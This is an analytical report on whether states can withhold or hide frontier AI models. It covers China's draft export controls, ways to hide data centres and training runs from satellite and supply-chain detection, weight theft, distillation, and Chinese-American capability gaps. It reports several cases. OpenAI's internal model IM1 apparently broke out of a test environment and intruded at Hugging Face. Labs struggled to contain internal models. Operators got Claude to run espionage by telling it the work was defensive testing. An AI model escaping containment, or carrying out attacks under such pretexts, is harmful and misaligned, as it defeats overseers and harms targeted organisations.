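It isn't clear how automatic the licences would be. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said the practical meaning of the fast process was uncertain and thought the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals that put the strongest Chinese models on foreign clouds. Akin adds that the ministry hasn't released all the details. If officials can refuse an "automatic" licence or leave an application undecided, the draft gives them a veto over each large open release. Otherwise, it gives them little more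 than advance notice.

The exemption for public technology also covers only what a company has published. If a model passed a threshold, a company that had published the model's weights would still need a licence to share unpublished training methods with a partner abroad.

### The registration duty

One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry, even if the export began before that date. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner, and in any other case the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk reads the rule on foreign owners as a response to the Manus deal, since a company could no longer escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters.

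Exporters must judge for themselves whether the registration duty applies to them. Those it covers must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence, and that the proposed bans and licensing requirements aren't yet in force. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

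Registration hasn't stopped open releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The state had an interest in advertising smooth cases, but other companies have released weights since then. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after the report, although that model has well over two trillion parameters. In late November China Telecom, a state-owned company, released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, which is far below the size threshold.

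### What companies have held back

Other companies have published less than before. In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, that Tencent had cut offensive cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They present these changes as following the government's proposal.

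The timing of the companies' decisions to keep models closed is consistent with government pressure, but it doesn't prove that the government caused them. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, months before the draft and the reported meetings, and Webster attributed that to business strategy. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, so a closed flagship brings customers to its own servers. ByteDance's top products were also closed in July. For these two companies, the draft may have supported a choice they had already made for commercial reasons.

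The cuts to cyber abilities look more like a response to official worries, since they match the draft's entries on malicious code and software flaws. But companies may also have made them because of their own concerns about misuse. Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models were reaching the point where their cyber abilities could do real harm.

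Filters on a company's servers don't protect downloaded copies, so a company that publishes weights has to weaken the model itself, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this approach was good value but imperfect. It also allows a new kind of withholding, in which a company publishes the weakened model and keeps a stronger version for itself or its government. None of the reports suggests that Tencent or Moonshot has done so.

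### Closing the models, or gaining the power to close them

One reading is that Beijing has begun to close Chinese models. This fits the summer meetings, the low parameter threshold, Alibaba's latest release and the case Chinese experts made for the draft. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) that updating the list would help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

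The other reading, which Thorbecke defends in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, is that Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow of weights now but is making clear that it can. The catalogue has worked this way in other industries. ChinaTalk describes it as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Beijing can benefit from the power to cut off supply without using it. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, insists in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) that most AI technology will remain free to export, but a government would want foreign customers to hear that whether or not it was true.

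The second reading fits the evidence better so far. If Beijing had wanted to stop the outflow in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the obvious model to block, but its weights were released on schedule. In July, Webster named two signs to watch for. The first was companies releasing their top models only in closed form after previously publishing them, and the second was government-required limits in open models. Alibaba's latest Qwen partly fits the first, although the company had closed a top model before. Tencent and Moonshot have limited their open models, but there is no public evidence that the government required it. A refused or delayed licence for an open release would be a stronger sign, but that can't happen until the new rules take effect.

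The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Until the ministries put a revised catalogue into force, companies can keep publishing large models without the new licence, but they have to register first. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to hurry, because weights published before the rules take effect will be exempt.

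## Could a state hide a frontier model altogether?

The American and Chinese rules deal mainly with models that a company intends to sell or publish. A state could avoid disputes over access if its rivals never learned that a model existed. It might then have to hide the data centre, the training run and the finished model's abilities. If it trained the model in a known data centre, it would have to hide only the training run and the model's abilities.

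There is no public evidence that any state has hidden a frontier model altogether. Much of the research comes from people who design treaties to limit AI and want to know how a government might cheat. The evidence on finished models comes from companies, which often use a model for weeks or months before the public can.

### How analysts find a data centre

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large AI data centre needs cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as features that help to distinguish such a site from a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables are still visible. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the site's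 power use, and then a rough number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each led to an estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment can go wrong. Epoch's researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

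Small sites are the bigger gap in detection. Analysts measure sites in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips for a site that size fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

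The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognises data centres. The program identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit may be lower. But recognising a data centre is easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch starts its search with news reports, company announcements and earlier research, and it finds that sites under 100 MW are much easier to miss.

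Electricity use gives a second clue. A 10 MW site draws about the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads, and so do between 335 and 1,325 known data centres. A state can also generate power on site and keep its utilities' records from foreigners. Very large sites are harder to power secretly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that hundreds of thousands of chips use as much electricity as a small city and that the transmission lines show up even in public satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but that would take a long time and the digging would be visible to satellites.

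Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to other owners. Most of these other owners probably aren't hiding anything, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes them as mainly smaller cloud companies, along with national AI projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for.

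Epoch's ownership figures don't track where the chips are, however, and the records also miss smuggling. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A Chinese state project could also buy AI chips from Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies are already short of chips, and they couldn't use any that Beijing put into a secret site.

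The last source of evidence is people. A data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, parts suppliers and researchers, and any of them might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, points out that suppliers also keep documents about many specialised components besides chips. A small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces, and a state can threaten those who know about it. In the summer, for example, Chinese officials considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

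### How much analysts have already found

Open sources locate a large and growing share of the world's AI computing power. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of it. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44%. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%.

The other half isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later. Its coverage of China is much poorer. Only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that displays Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, in a model of data centre activity that it sells to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale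 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more than either, but they don't publish what they find.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

The detection limit matters only if a site below it could train a useful model. The time a training run takes is

t = C / (N × r)

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips and r the useful operations per chip per second. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. In practice chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable assumption. For 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in China's draft rules, 10,000 chips would need 10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. For 2 × 10^25, roughly the size of the largest Chinese runs known in October, they would need about 58 days.

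| Chips | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 58 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 29 days |

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues use 10^15 operations a second per chip, which would cut the time from 290 days to 116. But both figures cover only the final training run. Developers also test many designs on a smaller scale and repeat runs that fail, so a hidden site with 10,000 chips would probably need more than a year to produce a model of that size.

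A state could therefore match the scale of the largest known Chinese runs at a site near the detection limit, but it would struggle to keep up with the American frontier. In November 2025 Epoch projected that the largest training run would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend continued, which is 250 times as many chips. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power the hidden site needs for a given ability, but they would help the large, visible sites too.

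### Buried, disguised and divided sites

A state willing to pay more could try to hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The most exotic option is to put the servers on the sea floor, in sealed pods cooled by seawater. In 2018 Microsoft sank a pod of 864 servers off Orkney and left it there for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander runs a few commercial pods off Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 pods. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat, because even a slow current of about 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming below 0.3°C,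 which is within natural variation. Listening devices would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the pods, and so probably inside the state's territorial waters.

Repairs would be the main difficulty with hiding a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod underwater. A state could install many spare parts and connections, but that would be expensive and cause long delays. It would also have to lay a power cable, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world can do that. Other states can track those ships, so they would be more likely to notice the construction and maintenance than the finished site.

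Teague and colleagues think a state would do better to build on land. It could put the chips in a mine, generate its own power and pass the building work off as mining. It could also use an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Rivals might find these sites more easily than pods once the sites were running, but would be less likely to notice their construction. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a well-hidden site with strict security would be hard to find through inspections, images and supplier records.

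A state might also divide the run among several sites. Training used to require one site because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate data centres with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Two such clusters would equal the site in the example above, each using about 5 MW. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. But each extra site brings more staff and deliveries, and so more chances for somebody to notice.

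### Training inside a known data centre

It may be simpler for a state to leave the site visible and hide only what it is used for. A big data centre runs many jobs at once, and Epoch AI cautions that a site isn't necessarily devoted to a single training run. Satellite images can show that a building holds tens of thousands of chips and uses a lot of power, but not what the chips are computing. Outsiders often don't know who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret.

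The largest sites now have so many chips that a big training run could use only a small part of one. Epoch forecast that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At the speed assumed above, 1% of those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about seven months. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The whole site could do the same in a month.

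Electronic surveillance wouldn't necessarily reveal the run. The chips exchange their updates over the building's internal network, and the outside connection carries only occasional traffic, such as a download of training data. The operator can also disconnect the network from the outside world. A training run might produce a telltale pattern of power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could recognise it if a state was trying to disguise it. Inspectors could learn more if the state agreed to give them access to the chips.

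The secret therefore depends mostly on the people who know about the training run. In the United States, a company would usually own the site and employ the engineers, so the government would need the company's cooperation and probably its staff's silence.

### How far unreleased models run ahead

A model leaves little physical evidence once training is over. The weights of even a very large model fit on a hard drive, and Moonshot recommends a minimum of 64 chips to run Kimi K3, far too few for satellites to detect. Heavy use would take many more chips, but the state could use those in a data centre that others already know about.

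AI companies' undisclosed models show how long a frontier model can stay hidden. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, but it gives no calculation or source for this figure. It attributes the delay to the weeks engineers need to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. Its example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. During those months the public had no access to o3 but knew that it existed and roughly how good it was.

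AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) estimates more loosely that models spend months inside a company before release. Its example is also a model that the developer had announced, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. Claude Mythos is a better test because outsiders learned of it by accident. Anthropic had finished training it by 26 March 2026 and released Fable 5, the first public model of that class, on 9 June. The public therefore waited more than ten weeks, which roughly agrees with the two-month estimate and suggests that the true figure may be somewhat higher.

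The value of these leads also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* points out that two months of inside knowledge is worth far more when progress is faster, so a state two months ahead of its rivals would gain more from that lead if AI were speeding up AI research.

In all these cases a company was withholding the model, and its own government may not have known about it either. The America First Policy Institute notes that the voluntary testing framework in the June executive order covers only models that a company plans to release. The export directive of 12 June had a similar gap, because it named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggested Anthropic finished training a successor later that month. If so, foreign employees who had to stop using Mythos 5 could have worked with a stronger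 model. The institute wants the government to learn of any model that beats its developer's previous best on the classified test, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Until it does, Washington can't be sure it knows about every model it might want to keep from China.

Outsiders know even less about China. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a member of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, who assumed that China's best models were "behind the curtain". He offered this as a prudent assumption, and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* offers three guesses about what would happen if a Chinese company built a model like Mythos. The company might release it with little interference, the state might give it first to ministries and then to trusted companies, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries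 while outsiders heard only rumours.

### The debate over internal-only models

The estimates above depend on companies eventually releasing their best models, which became less certain in 2026. In April, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for internal use. In August, Anthropic said in a risk report that it had no plan to release an internal "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had told the public about the model, but outsiders couldn't test it.

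Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

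OpenAI's IM1 gives Anthropic's objection some support, since that internal-only model was still the main source of the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models internal. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. If companies did keep such models internal, the next release would no longer close the gap between the best public models and the best models that exist. A government that persuaded such a company to share its model could become the only outside user without ordering the company to refuse others.

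### Could a superintelligence project stay secret?

The disagreement is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every intellectual task. A state that expected to build it first would have a strong reason to hide the attempt.

Some doubt that such a large project could stay secret. Epoch's researchers say the chillers at the largest sites are hard to hide, and the sites they tracked took one to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Scher and colleagues say that even a classified programme would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. It would also involve many people, however carefully the state divided up the work. During the Second World War the United States kept the scientists at Los Alamos in an isolated community and barred them from communicating with the outside world. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues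 that such constraints would be unlikely to work today, partly because more powers are now in the race.

The argument that a state could hide a frontier model rests on gaps in detection. Perhaps a million chips are unaccounted for, training can be split across several sites, and data centres can look like mines or factories. A million chips would be enough for a very large project if one state held them all, but there is no sign that one does. They are more likely to be spread among many owners, most of them innocent.

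Whether a state could hide the project depends largely on how many chips it would need, which nobody knows. If superintelligence takes millions, a state can't plausibly put them all in secret sites. If better algorithms cut the requirement to tens of thousands, the methods Koopmanschap and Barten describe could miss the project. A state could also do the work openly as ordinary AI development and hide only how far it had got. Rivals would then know about the data centre, and perhaps the project, but not whether it was close to succeeding. The doubters' evidence on chillers and chip purchases doesn't rule that out.

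A state would find a frontier-scale computing site hardest to hide, a finished model's abilities easier, and a training run inside a known site easiest. Analysts with no spies or legal powers have already located about half the world's AI computing power. Companies have kept a finished model's abilities quiet for weeks or months, but each new user might talk about them, and the model's actions can reveal them, as IM1's break-in did. A training run inside a known site is easiest to hide because outsiders can see the building but not the work inside it.

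## How long would a withheld model stay exclusive?

A state that withholds a model has it to itself only until a rival gets a substitute, meaning another model of roughly the same capability. The exclusive period runs from the state's first use of the model to that moment. A rival can end it by stealing the weights or by training its own model, perhaps using the withheld model's answers. A rival without a substitute can still get some of the benefit by using the withheld model through false or resold accounts.

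### Stealing the weights

Theft is the fastest route because a trained model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, copying the file over a link that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) a second takes

t = (2.8 × 10^12 × 8) / 10^9 ≈ 22,400 seconds

or a little over six hours. A thief with enough chips can then run the model almost at once. The owner still has the original and may not notice anything.

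The size of the file also helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and that they are harder to smuggle out than an idea. A hosted model sends out mostly text, which takes little bandwidth, so its owner can cap outgoing traffic. With a cap of 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take 26 days, and somebody might notice.

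AI Frontiers summarises five security levels for protecting weights, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed in 2024. The lowest, SL1, keeps out hobby hackers. Each higher level assumes a more skilled, focused and better-funded attacker, and SL5 has to hold against the best espionage organisations. These have 1,000 or more staff and can work on one target for years. They can recruit employees, tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre, and work out secrets from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 2025 that a national AI project would need SL5 if it was so important that a state would make stealing from it a top priority.

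The leading laboratories probably fell well short of that in 2026. The evidence is indirect, since a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. IAPS consulted 21 security experts and concluded that AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also suggests weak security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had isolated the test environment from which its models broke out. Although this was a model escape rather than espionage, a company that is wrong about what its machines can reach can't be sure what might leave them.

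Staff are the other weak point. By some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so strict vetting would exclude or delay many of the people a project would want to hire. Nevo thinks this is manageable, because most researchers don't need direct access to a frontier model's full weights and only a small group would have to work under SL5 rules.

In July and September 2026, American officials accused Chinese laboratories of copying models' outputs and using banned chips, but not of stealing weights. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, because the owner would not notice a competent theft.

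Atomic espionage in the 1940s is the obvious precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and historians generally think the spying saved it a year or two. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and this largely set the pace. A state that stole a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only chips, which it may already have. But nobody could memorize the weights, as Fuchs could the main points of the bomb design. A stolen model would also start to fall behind as soon as the owner trained the next one, whereas the bomb design stayed useful for years.

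### Learning from the model's answers

A rival that can't get the weights can still learn from the model's output through distillation. The term originally meant only training a new model to match the probabilities that a stronger model gave to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually collect a stronger model's text through its paid interface and train their own model to predict it. This produces a new set of weights, not a copy of the stronger model's.

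Distillation gets around the security measures that protect weights, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out. It also takes fewer chips, because the American company's servers produce the training data. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil that model.

American companies and officials made the accusation repeatedly in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026). In July, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency said that six Chinese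 companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

Two days later Anthropic published much larger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these for the four companies with the best-known models:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
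|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic said that Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that the results went into training Alibaba's Qwen models. It also said that Moonshot had forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies to those customers as Kimi's.

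These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much each one added to the final model. But more than 3,500 accounts sent an identical instruction that extracts reasoning, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations, saying that they lack evidence and that American companies have distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). The translators note that the ministry denies the practice in China but also calls it widespread in both countries. Chinese scholars mostly dispute how serious it is. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* argues that distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status, that American firms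 have used it on one another, and that Washington has turned it into a security issue. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls it a widely accepted industry technique.

The ministry's best argument is that Chinese models have appeared very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy. The public could use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and training a model that large takes longer, so Fable 5 can't have contributed much to it. Anthropic's older Opus models could have contributed a good deal, since they were available for months and received most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded.

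### What distillation can transfer

Step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, and it is expensive to develop. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, found published Chinese research on extracting it and avoiding detection. Much of this work was by researchers affiliated with the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

American companies now hide most of that reasoning from users. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Anthropic's early estimate that its new defences cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate for recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But researchers have found a way around this by training a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on the reconstructions improved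 greatly.

Coding ability is harder to protect. When a model works as a programming agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer sees every action even if the reasoning stays hidden. A rival can also run the code to check which attempts succeeded, and train only on those.

Distillation can't copy a skill that safeguards keep out of the stronger model's answers. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Distillation also seems to help less with the broad ability a model gains in the first and largest stage of training. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that model "somewhat distilled" and further behind in the first stage than in later training.

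The best estimate of how much distillation narrows the American lead comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, as ChinaTalk describes it. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. From past trends, the institute calculates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and it estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those. The 6.5-month figure relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. ChinaTalk thinks China may gain more than 6.5 months in total by following, since a laboratory a few months behind can also buy the same training data later for less.

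### Using a rival's model directly

A state may need only an account to use a company's AI model for a single operation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, disclosed in November, that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators built a system around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The AI then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

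Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work, and most of their tools were simple and publicly available. Even so, Chinese spies were using an American company's model, running on that company's servers, against targets that may have included its other customers.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but Chinese users still get access to it. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that proxy services resell access to the main Western models. ChinaTalk describes a large grey market in China of "transfer stations" that route requests through other countries. Some of these stations reportedly sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

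A borrowed model is much less useful to a state than its own. The owner can close the account, as Anthropic did, and can read what the user typed. Exame reports that the exchanges in Anthropic's September report included sensitive information from multinational companies and state-linked users. An intelligence service that relies on an American model gives the company, and perhaps the US government, a record of its targets. It would accept that for some operations but probably not for its most secret ones.

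Limiting access to approved users makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A spy inside any of the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview might have been able to use the model.

### How far behind the followers are

Training an equivalent model is the slowest way for a rival to catch up, but it is also the one the owner can do least about. Evaluators measure how far a follower is behind by giving many models the same tests and combining each model's results into one score. The gap is the number of months between the follower's release and the release of the first leading model to reach its score.

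*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, shows how much the measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

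Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to late 2025, and by seven months on average. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the US government's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4, the best Chinese model it had tested by the spring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers both general ability and hacking, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure based on dozens of tests.

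| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 and American, general ability | April 2026 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
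| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American, general ability | December 2026 | 6.5 |

The two kinds of comparison largely overlap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The figures still disagree, partly because the tests and methods differ. A follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, and the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching it to either one overestimates or underestimates the gap. Drawing smooth trend lines through both sets of scores avoids this error but hides sudden jumps.

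Release dates also leave out the time American companies keep finished models to themselves. Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months, bringing its estimate of the true gap to about nine.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the abilities that followers have now. A state that withholds a model needs to know how long followers will take to match it. These two lengths of time are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and the institute warns that its earlier results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

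### Kimi K3 as a test

Kimi K3 closed the gap with American models on some measures but not on others. Within a day of its release, it led a public, user-voted ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5, according to The Decoder. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text, while costing 40% less. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

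The gap was also wide in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

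The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. The simulated network also had no defenders. On a real network, a rival could retry to make up for a low success rate, but each failure might raise an alarm. Distillation may explain part of the gap, as The Decoder suggests, since Claude's filters would have kept most hacking material out of the training data.

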